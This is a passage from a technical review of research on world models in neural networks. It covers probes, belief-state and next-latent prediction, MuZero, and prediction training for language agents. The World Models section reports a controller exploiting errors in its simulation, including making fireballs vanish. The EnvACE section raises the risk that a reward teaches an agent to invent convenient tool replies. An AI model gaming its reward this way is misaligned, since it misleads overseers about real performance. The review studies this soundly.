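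*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) similarly reports that as the number of training tasks increased, probes generally got better at reading mathematical properties that were never training targets. Successful transfer to a new task, however, depended on which tasks the network had learned together. Changing the number of tasks also changed how much the network practiced each one, and the experiment controlled for this in only one case.

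The diversity of training tasks also affects whether a network memorises them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) trained transformers to predict sequences such as balls drawn from an urn. If training uses only four urns, a network can memorise their contents and identify the urn from the first few balls. If training uses thousands, it does better to estimate the contents from the balls drawn, which also works for new urns. As the number of tasks increased, the transformers shifted from the memorising method to the general one.

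The memorising network may still have an internal model. In a world with only four urns, an ideal predictor's belief state is exactly the probability of each urn. The network's model fits the world it was trained on and fails only when a new urn is added.

### Training on the state or the rules

The most direct way to change the target is to train the network on the state itself. Balogh and Jelasity added a linear probe to the last layer of some chess networks and trained the whole network both to predict moves and to make the probe accurate. This made almost no difference to how easily the opponent could provoke illegal moves. The activation changes that would have improved the probe were nearly at right angles to those that would have improved the predicted move, so the two tasks used different parts of the activations.

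Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board found by their probes plays little part in most of the networks' predictions. But they tested only the last layer, where edits had no effect in Othello-GPT either, presumably because the network had already used the board. Their result shows that extra training on the board at the last layer doesn't help much, but the networks may still use the board in earlier layers, and training those layers on it might work better.

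Some networks were also trained to predict the full set of legal moves in each position instead of the one move that was played. This target distinguishes illegal moves from moves that are legal but bad, and with random games it seemed to make the networks more reliable. However, many of these networks suddenly became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training. A network that used only the rules and the current board would not be affected by the length of the game, so the better target had not removed all of the shortcuts.

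### Why next-token prediction does not require a summary

Suppose a robot's log records whether the bedroom door is open, then twenty floor readings unrelated to the door, then the state of the door again. To predict the last entry, a recurrent network has to carry the state of the door through all twenty readings. A transformer can predict each floor reading without representing the door at that position, then use attention to look up the first entry when it predicts the last one.

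*The Belief State Transformer* proves that a model can predict the next token perfectly without forming a belief state. The theorem does not imply that training will produce such a model. It also does not imply that the network lacks the information a belief state would contain, since attention can still retrieve it.

The same paper uses a puzzle where ordinary training fails. In a star graph, several separate paths lead out from a central node. The network receives a shuffled list of connections, the centre and a target at the end of one path, and it has to write out that path. During training, its input always includes the correct nodes so far, so after the first step it can follow the only connection onwards. Only the first step requires working out which path reaches the target. Networks trained to predict the next token learn to follow connections and guess the first step, so with five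 paths they succeed a fifth of the time.

Once the network has perfected this shortcut, it has little left to learn from. The paper proves that finding the right first step is then at least as hard as learning parity, which means learning to tell whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. Gradient descent is bad at learning parity because a rule that uses only some of the relevant digits does no better than guessing.

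The Belief State Transformer adds a second network that reads the end of the sequence backwards. Let $F$ be the encoding of the beginning, up to position $t$, and $B$ the encoding of the end, from position $t+k$. From these, the output layers predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end, with the penalty

$$-\log p_{\text{next}}(x_{t+1} \mid F, B) \;-\; \log p_{\text{prev}}(x_{t+k-1} \mid F, B) .$$

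If both predictions are perfect, $F$ must be a belief state. The network can start with an empty ending and predict the last token of the sequence, then add that token to the ending and predict the one before it, continuing until the ending meets the beginning. This generates the whole future with the correct probabilities without rereading the past, so $F$ must contain everything relevant to the future. In the log, $F$ would have to include the door at every position, because the network might have to predict the final entry from there.

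In the paper's experiments, this network solved star graphs with five paths and others with paths 20 nodes long. Without the backward reader or the previous-token target, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Probes could also predict every later node from the full network's activations, but not from those of an ordinary transformer. However, the original version trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer on short children's stories and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. An improved version predicted the next token as well as the ordinary transformer but trained at about a quarter of its speed.

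### How features without immediate use are learned

Ordinary next-token training nevertheless produces many features that are useless for the next token, such as the colour of an Othello disc that no legal move currently depends on. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by splitting up the training signal. For a given layer and position, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, which determines how training changes the weights, is exactly the sum of three parts:

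$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}} .$$

The direct part comes from predicting the token that follows that position. The pre-cached part comes from later positions, which use information from earlier ones through attention, so training can lead the model to compute information at an early position that only later ones need. The shared part arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Weights that compute a useful feature at one position will usually compute it at others too, even where it isn't useful.

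Rofin and colleagues first tested this on small tasks by blocking the signal from later positions, using separate weights for early and late positions, or doing both. Probes detected the useless features least reliably in networks with both changes. One task required two layers of attention to work together, and networks without the signal from later positions could not learn the solution.

The researchers trained an Othello network, then repeated the run to measure how much each part of the gradient pushed the network towards its final representation of the board. For squares that did not affect the legal moves, they could not distinguish the direct contribution from zero. The pre-cached contribution was small but positive, and the shared contribution was larger. Squares that did affect the legal moves also had a direct contribution, and probes read them more accurately. This explains why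 Othello networks tend to group boards with the same legal moves while still representing differences between them.

Next-token prediction doesn't require a transformer to summarise the past at every position, but much of the training signal pushes it to do so anyway. This reconciles the theorem about next-token prediction with the many representations of belief states and game boards that researchers have found in transformers.

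In tiny language models trained on children's stories, blocking the signal from later positions raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Simple grammatical features remained just as readable, so the extra loss must come from something more complex. Rofin and colleagues could not retrain a larger language model, so they erased features in the already trained Gemma-2-2B and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. Features that mostly affected later tokens contributed less to linear predictions of the text up to five tokens ahead. The researchers take this as strong evidence that look-ahead in language models is a by-product of features that are immediately useful. This may be true of ordinary text on average, but an average would barely reflect rare cases of planning, such as choosing a rhyme in advance.

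### Predicting the next internal state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a target that makes a transformer behave more like a recurrent network. Let $h_t$ be the vector that its last layer produces at position $t$. A small extra network receives $h_t$ and the next token and predicts $h_{t+1}$. It can then apply the same step to its own prediction to reach $h_{t+2}$ and so on, for $d$ steps. If $\hat h_{t+i}$ is the prediction for $i$ steps ahead, the loss is

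$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) + \frac{\lambda_1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} S(h_{t+i}, \hat h_{t+i}) + \frac{\lambda_2}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} D\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+i})\big) ,$$

averaged over positions. The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. The second penalises the distance $S$ between the actual vectors and the predicted ones. The third penalises differences $D$ between the next-token probabilities that the two vectors give, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each penalty. Training treats the actual vectors $h_{t+i}$ as fixed targets, partly to stop the network from making them all alike, which would make them easy to predict.

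Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the next-token predictions and the one-step state predictions are perfect, $h_t$ is a belief state. The argument resembles the one for the Belief State Transformer, but runs forwards. We can draw a next token from the probabilities $h_t$ gives, compute the next vector from $h_t$ and that token, and repeat, so $h_t$ determines the probability of every possible continuation. In the log example, each vector now has to include the door, because otherwise the extra network could not predict the last vectors from the earlier ones. Larger values of $d$ are unnecessary for the proof but provide more training signal.

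The theorem does not guarantee a compact summary. A vector that contained the entire log would satisfy both conditions, and two routes to the same corner could still produce different vectors. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the network discards irrelevant history.

On random walks through Manhattan, the additional target reduced the effective number of dimensions in the last layer from 160 to 53. The compression score, which measures whether a network treats different routes to the same corner alike, rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and success with random detours rose from 85 to 95 per cent. In a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target number, accuracy rose from 33.1 to 54.8 per cent with one-step prediction. The network also solved nearly all star graphs with seven paths, where the Belief State Transformer began to fail.

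In another experiment, two-layer transformers had to track rearrangements of five objects. After training on sequences of 12 tokens, the transformers failed on sequences of 36. The small extra network, running alone after the first token, was still right more than 95 per cent of the time, so it had learned a transition model that worked for much longer sequences than it was trained on. But engineers had built this component for that purpose, and the transformer doesn't need it to produce text after training.

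Beckmann and colleagues examined two of Teoh and colleagues' Manhattan networks, which had the same size and training data but different targets. With next-latent prediction, a probe could predict where a move would lead for 94.8 per cent of legal moves, compared with 81.9 per cent without it. This is expected because the next internal state depends on which street the taxi takes. But the taxi's behaviour hardly changed. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 96.7 to 97.3 per cent, and success with heavy detours rose from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent. These detours used the least likely legal moves, which may be why the gain was smaller than with random detours. With only one network per target, such small differences could be due to chance.

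A better representation of the streets may have made little difference because the ordinary network already had a good one and failed mainly by losing track of its position. Whether next-latent prediction improved the representation at all depends on the test. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction and fed in a move, the correct next intersection was among the five directions that grew most for only 17.5 per cent of streets, compared with 39.7 per cent in the ordinary network. They distrust this test because it gives the network only one past position instead of the several it normally uses. The claim that next-latent prediction improves the map of the streets is therefore supported by probes but not by an intervention.

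### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a simpler change. Extra output layers predict the second, third and later tokens from the same vector, and engineers usually discard these layers after training. Training with these extra predictions forces the vector to contain some information about tokens beyond the next one, but *The Belief State Transformer* proves that multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state either.

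A network that predicts several future tokens, each with a separate output layer, can give the correct probabilities for each token without learning a belief state. Suppose that after one history the next two bits are random but always equal, and after another they are random but always different. In both cases each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network can give the correct probabilities for each bit without distinguishing the two histories. A belief state has to distinguish them, because 00 can follow only the first.

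In practice, multi-token prediction can achieve much the same results as next-latent prediction when it predicts enough tokens ahead. In Teoh and colleagues' Manhattan experiment, predicting eight extra tokens reduced the effective dimensions to 58 and raised success with random detours to 95 per cent, but did not improve the compression score. In the number puzzle, multi-token prediction with eight extra tokens was 57.3 per cent accurate, close to the 58.7 per cent for next-latent prediction. With only one extra token, the figures were 39.2 per cent for multi-token prediction and 54.8 per cent for next-latent prediction.

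*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a side effect of training a network to predict more than one step ahead. Suppose the training data contain only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. A network that also predicts two steps ahead learns that A leads to E. Since D leads to E as well, this training strengthens the network's link from A to D, even though no route connects them. Zhong and colleagues observed this in a minimal linear model that started with uniform weights.

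They then trained six-layer transformers to find routes in graphs with 100 nodes. Networks trained to predict more tokens ahead had more similar activations for different routes that reached the same place with the same goal. In random graphs, this similarity rose from 0.29 with next-token prediction to 0.44 with four-token prediction. But the total probability of illegal moves also rose, from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Merging histories that lead to the same future can therefore blur differences in which moves are possible now.

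Zhong and colleagues' remedy also trains the predicted vectors to match the network's actual later vectors, much as next-latent prediction does. In the same graphs, it raised the probability of legal moves to 99.0 per cent and kept the higher similarity. The results were less clear for shortest routes through Manhattan. The compression score was 0.108 with next-token prediction, 0.114 with eight-token prediction and 0.143 with eight-token prediction plus the remedy. But precision in distinguishing different states fell from 0.357 with next-token prediction to 0.293 with eight-token prediction, and the remedy left it at 0.285.

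All these compression scores are low. Networks trained on random walks with ordinary next-token prediction scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on similar tests. In the Manhattan experiments, changing the training routes has so far made a much larger difference than changing the prediction target.

### Larger language models

The evidence from language models is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 58.8 per cent with next-token prediction alone and 59.2 per cent when next-latent prediction two steps ahead was added. Adding multi-token prediction instead did not improve accuracy. Adding either objective made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token.

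One result suggests that next-latent prediction affected the models' internal states. The small extra network was trained to predict at most two steps ahead, but on Wikipedia text it could draft an average of 4.6 tokens that the main model accepted. The main model's internal states were therefore fairly predictable over several tokens of ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues did not examine what those states represented.

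*The Belief State Transformer* mentions that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, trained it to predict two tokens ahead and found that this helped. That finding is about performance, not internal models. Researchers have shown the large effects of training data and targets on internal maps, boards and belief states only in networks that learned a single game, city or type of puzzle.

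## How reinforcement learning changes the internal model

Training on recorded games or taxi rides penalizes a network for every wrong prediction, including those that wouldn't matter to a player or driver. Training by reward favors a prediction only if it helps the agent earn more reward. The agent also collects its own data, so it gets little practice with actions it rarely takes. How much of the world its internal model covers therefore depends on what the reward requires and whether engineers add a separate prediction target.

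### Agents with a built-in model

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built an agent from three separately trained parts. A vision network learned to compress each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers from which a decoder could rebuild the frame. A recurrent memory network learned to predict how likely each possible next list was, given the current list, the agent's action and the network's own memory. Only the controller, which chose the actions, learned from reward, and in a car-racing game it had 867 adjustable numbers.

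The controller averaged 632 points when it received only the compressed frame and 906 when it could also read the memory network's state. That state already contained information about what was likely to happen next, so the controller benefited from a transition model by reacting to the state, without ever simulating possible actions.

In another game, where the player has to dodge fireballs, the memory network also learned to predict whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's simulation. When the simulation had almost no randomness, the controller survived there for an average of 2,086 out of 2,100 time steps. In the real game it survived for an average of 193, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. The simulated monsters had never fired, so the controller had not learned to dodge. In other runs it found ways of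 moving that made simulated fireballs disappear. With more randomness in the simulation, the controller survived for an average of 918 steps there but 1,092 in the real game. Reward can thus train an agent to exploit the errors of its own model, especially in situations that the model's training data did not cover.

Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns a model that predicts observations. Dreamer's policy learns only from experience that the model generates (He, Moerland and colleagues, *What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023).

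MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, has a different kind of model. An encoder turns the board or screen at time $t$ into a vector $z^0$. A dynamics network takes a vector $z^k$ and an action, and outputs the next vector $z^{k+1}$ and a predicted reward $u^k$. From each vector, a further network computes a policy $\pi^k$ and a value $v^k$, the total future reward the agent can expect. MuZero chooses its moves with a tree search that tries out sequences of actions on this model. In training, the dynamics network runs through $K$ actions that the agent really took, and the penalty is

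$$\sum_{k} \left[\, \ell_r(u^k, r_{t+k}) + \ell_\pi(\pi^k, \hat\pi_{t+k}) + \ell_v(v^k, \hat v_{t+k}) \,\right] ,$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the actual reward, $\hat\pi_{t+k}$ is how often the search tried each action, and $\hat v_{t+k}$ combines the rewards of the next few steps with the search's estimate of the rest. Nothing in this formula compares $z^k$ with the real situation after $k$ actions, whereas next-latent prediction does compare predicted internal states with actual ones.

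### What a model of reward can leave out

Suppose a robot vacuum works in two corridors, one carpeted and one tiled. Each is a row of five squares with a dock on square 5. The robot can move one square left or right at a time, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the dock. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent, the best achievable value is 1 on square 4, 0.9 on square 3, 0.81 on square 2 and 0.73 on square 1. A model with only five states, one for each square, can therefore predict every reward and value correctly for any sequence of moves. It doesn't need to represent which corridor the robot is in, or anything else that doesn't affect the robot's movement or reward.

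A model trained to predict the robot's camera images would have to distinguish carpet from tiles. That would use capacity without helping with this task, which is the main argument for MuZero's design. The smaller model becomes a disadvantage when the owner starts to reward only the dock in the tiled corridor, because the robot can't learn the new values until its model distinguishes the two corridors again.

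In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) formally define what such a model must preserve. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct value for each of them. A model that meets this condition for all deterministic policies is good enough for optimal planning, but one that has to meet it only for "always drive right" can be wrong about the command L in any way. Grimm and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper limit on the model's error in value, so a loss of zero would guarantee value equivalence for the policies concerned.

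He et al. trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout, and compared the rewards each agent's model predicted with the rewards in the real game. Even for the agent's own behaviour, the predictions were accurate only over short sequences of actions, and the error grew with each step across the five or ten steps covered in training. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't find a better policy if the model underrates it.

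MuZero's search normally favours actions that its policy network recommends. To test the model on its own, He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. Unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The guidance apparently keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

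Jinke He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the agent a better representation of values and policies. They did not run the same tests on a model trained to predict observations, so their experiments don't show that the prediction target makes the model narrow. The narrow range of training data may matter just as much. Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network predicted observations, and it still failed in situations that were rare in its training data, which came from random play.

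### Prediction without a reward for prediction

Engineers gave all these agents a prediction target. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) asked whether reward alone could produce a predictive model. At each step, their agent saw the real observation only with probability $p$. Otherwise it saw the output of a second network, which took the previous observation (real or generated) and the last action as input. The agent was not told which it received. Training adjusted both networks to increase reward, without comparing the generated observations with the real ones.

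One task was to swing up a pole that hangs from a cart and then balance it. The agent usually succeeded even when it saw only a tenth of the real observations, and it succeeded about half the time when it saw a twentieth. To test whether the second network had become a model of the pole, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and tried them on the real task. Networks developed with $p$ at about 3 to 5 per cent were the most useful. Some of the resulting policies could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly. They did better than policies trained inside a network of the same size that had learned to predict observations directly, but this advantage disappeared when the direct predictor was ten times as wide. At high values of $p$, the agent could manage without predictions, and no useful model formed.

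The models that did form had gaps where accuracy did not matter. In one model, of a task where the agent swings a pole up and balances it, the pole came to rest at a slight angle. Balancing a nearly upright pole takes only small corrections and an occasional look, so the reward did little to improve that part of the model. Swinging the pole up is harder and depended more on the predictions. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical network correctly predicted how the view would change when the agent moved down or right, but not when it moved up or left. Accurate predictions for two directions were enough for the agent to manage the task.

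These results show that reward can train a transition model, but the agent's design made this likely. The second network had to output something in the form of an observation, and the policy had to act on it, so learning a predictive model was an obvious solution, though not the only one. In the grid world, a different network architecture scored almost as well with transitions that nobody could interpret. The Sokoban agents are better evidence because they learned to plan without any such component.

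### Varied goals, memory and long horizons

An agent with one easy task may need hardly any model. Freeman and colleagues demonstrate this with the task of balancing a pole that is already upright. They choose random parameters for a model of the pole's dynamics, work out controls that would stabilise the modelled pole, and apply them to the real one. This works for many choices of parameters, even though the modelled pole may have the wrong length and weight, because constant feedback corrects the errors before they build up.

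When its goals vary, a robot can no longer treat the two corridors as the same place, because it sometimes has to reach the carpeted dock and sometimes the tiled one. The theorem on goal depth generalizes this point, but only for agents that are already competent. It does not show that training on varied goals leads a model-free agent to form a model.

There is some experimental evidence on memory as well as Nayebi's theorem. Freeman and colleagues' experiment does not test the theorem, but it points the same way, because useful models formed when the agent had to go without observations for long stretches. In a car-racing game, the second network's internal features were most useful for driving when $p$ was about 40 per cent. With too few real observations, the agent lost its place on the track and had little chance to learn.

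Training on long tasks probably encourages an agent to learn a predictive model only if early choices have late consequences that the agent can't correct. Keeping a pole upright for an hour needs no more foresight than doing so for a minute. In Sokoban, many mistakes are permanent, which may be why agents learned to plan there. However, this comparison involves different agents and different games. A controlled experiment would vary how reversible the moves are within one game.

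### Training language agents to predict

Language models start with a great deal of information about what actions do, but as agents they often choose commands that fail. In 2026 several groups tried to improve these agents by training them to predict the environment's outputs. The three methods below get their training signal from different sources.

In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reward a model for accurate predictions before it learns any task. The model reads the history and an action, reasons about the effect and writes the observation it expects. A separate network turns the predicted and actual observations into vectors, and the reward is 1 if the vectors are similar enough and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward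 at this stage does not depend on task success, though ordinary training on task success can follow.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train the same network to predict the words of each reply it receives while it also learns from task success. Ordinary next-token training made the agents worse because replies contain unpredictable details such as product codes. The usual penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the actual token, and it gives these unpredictable tokens the most influence on training. They use $1 - p$ instead, which multiplies each token's influence by $p$, so a token with a probability of 1 per cent has a hundredth of its former influence. They also ignore tokens whose probability is already above 20 per cent, and reduce the weight of prediction as the agent gets better at the task.

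In *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model issues a command to a software tool, writes the tool's reply itself and continues from there. The only reward is for completing the task, as judged by a program or another language model, and this reward trains both the commands and the invented replies.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping), and τ²-Bench (customer-service requests that the agent handles with software tools). The τ²-Bench results come from different test conditions, so they are comparable only within a row.

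| Method | Language model | Benchmark | Baseline | With prediction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, prediction only | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 13.0 (untrained) | 32.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, prediction only | Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench | 31.9 (untrained) | 38.8 |
| Yu and colleagues, then task reward | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 81.0 (task reward only) | 87.9 |
| Yu and colleagues, then task reward | Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench | 38.0 (task reward only) | 43.7 |
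| Lu, Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 70.0 (task reward only) | 77.9 |
| Lu, Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 60.6 (task reward only) | 68.6 |
| Lu, Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 77.6 (task reward only) | 80.6 |
| EnvACE | Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench | 31.2 (standard GRPO) | 36.7 |

Joint training helped most where task reward alone gave the agent almost nothing to learn from. A small Llama model trained only on task success solved 4.0 per cent of WebShop tasks, because it hardly ever succeeded in training and so received almost no reward. Adding the prediction target raised this to 62.2 per cent.

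The results for EnvACE are the hardest to interpret as evidence about an internal model. A reward for success could teach the model to invent convenient answers, much as the controller in the fireball game learned in a world without fireballs. But the model also improved on τ²-Bench, where it doesn't write the answers, so it learned something of wider use. Xu and colleagues also had the trained model rehearse each task twice in private before the real attempt. In a single run, this raised the success rate from 31.4 to 38.0 per cent, while rehearsals by the untrained model raised it only to 32.2 per cent. Both results measure success rather than whether the invented answers are true.

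### False observations and coin flips

An agent may improve after prediction training without learning anything true about its environment, because the training also gives it practice at reasoning and at answering in the required form. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, an audit that Che, Yan and colleagues published in September 2026, separates these effects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward like that of Yu and colleagues and added two controls.

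In one control, the correct answers were shuffled among the training examples. The reward still depended on how closely the model's predicted observation matched a real one from the same environment, but the real one came from a different situation. After opening a drawer, for example, the model might be rewarded for predicting the contents of a fridge. In the other control, a coin flip decided every reward, so the reward contained no information about the environment or the model's answer.

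The table shows the results on ALFWorld in per cent. For the first column, another language model judged predictions on 1,200 new examples. The other columns give the share of tasks the agent solved in a single attempt, or at least once in 64 attempts. In one version of the test, the agent received a list of currently possible actions, and in the other it had to write its commands without that list.

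| Training | Correct predictions | List, 1 attempt | List, 64 attempts | No list, 1 attempt | No list, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

With the list, training on mismatched observations improved single-attempt success by about nine tenths as much as training on true ones, and training on coin flips by nearly three quarters as much. Without the list, both controls did better than the true observations. Che and colleagues found a similar separation when they trained the model to imitate a teacher that had seen the true or the mismatched observation. On VisualWebArena, where agents use websites through screenshots, coin-flip training raised the number of tasks solved at least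 once in 64 attempts from 70 to 80 out of 201.

Training changed how the agents chose actions. Before training, 63 per cent of the model's steps with the list led to no action because the command was malformed or impossible at that point. After any of the three kinds of training, the figure was below 20 per cent. The trained agents also reconsidered their choices more often and spent far fewer steps stuck in loops.

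Training on true observations improved the model's ability to predict the next observation. At 710 fixed decision points, the model trained on true observations favoured the real next observation over a false one by a factor about 10,000 times larger than the model trained on mismatched observations did. Yet after reasoning, the two models chose similar actions, so the extra information available to the network had little influence on its behaviour.

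The audit also has limits. In ALFWorld, coin flips raised prediction accuracy by 7 percentage points and true observations by 11, so true observations added little beyond the effect of the training procedure itself. ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, is a better test because true observations raised accuracy there from 36.7 to 71.7 per cent. But the agent was so weak at those tasks that true observations raised its single-attempt success only from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for mismatched observations and 1.3 per cent for coin flips. Mismatched observations also contain some information, because they show what replies in the environment usually look like. Finally, the accuracy test prompts the model for a prediction, and mismatched training may have taught it to answer that prompt wrongly without damaging whatever internal model it uses to act. Che and colleagues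 can't exclude this because they did not examine activations.

### Conflicting controls

Earlier experiments with similar controls had a different result. Lu, Lin and colleagues found that agents' success rate on ALFWorld was 77.9 per cent with prediction training on true pairs of actions and observations, 72.2 per cent when the pairs were shuffled, 69.8 per cent when the targets were random words, and 70.0 per cent without any prediction training. Most of the gain therefore depended on true information. The two findings are compatible because these agents were also learning from task success. They already learned to issue valid commands from that reward, so the side effects of prediction training could add little.

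The other conflict is harder to resolve. Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the same benchmark as the audit, but their control rewarded only the correct format. Success rose from 13.0 to just 15.1 per cent, a far smaller gain than Che and colleagues got from coin-flip rewards. The algorithm may explain the difference. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so once every answer has the right format, all rewards are equal and training stops. Coin flips keep producing different rewards, so the network keeps changing. Another possible reason is that the two groups collected their training examples with different models. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the audit's confidence intervals come from resampling tasks, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

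For now, a gain in task success after prediction training is evidence of a better internal model only if a control trained on false observations does clearly worse. The audit also does not settle whether true observations matter more when prediction training is followed by training on task success, the sequence for which Yu and colleagues reported their highest scores.

### When reward leads to a broad model

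Reinforcement learning favours shortcuts over better prediction when a simpler problem is limiting the agent's performance. In ALFWorld, the untrained model spent most of its steps on commands that did nothing, and almost any training that reduced the number of these commands raised its score. The joint-training experiment suggests that an agent gains more from predicting the results of its commands once it already issues valid ones.

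A single reward tends to produce a narrow model, accurate for the actions the agent usually takes and for the differences that affect its reward. Such a model is adequate until the goal or the agent's behavior changes, as when MuZero's early models were used to evaluate better policies. A broader model is worth learning for an agent that pursues many goals in one environment, has to act on what it can no longer see, or can't undo its mistakes. The proofs support this for goals and memory, but the experiments so far cover only a few small environments.

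Reward gives no direct credit for a correct prediction, but a separate training target can. Che and colleagues cite a study of Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues (2025), in which training a network to predict the cube's state made that state easier to read from the network's activations. The more accurately a probe could read the state, the more the network gained from later training on reward. There are few ways to solve a cube without tracking what each turn does, whereas an agent in a simulated kitchen can make up for a wrong prediction by opening another drawer.
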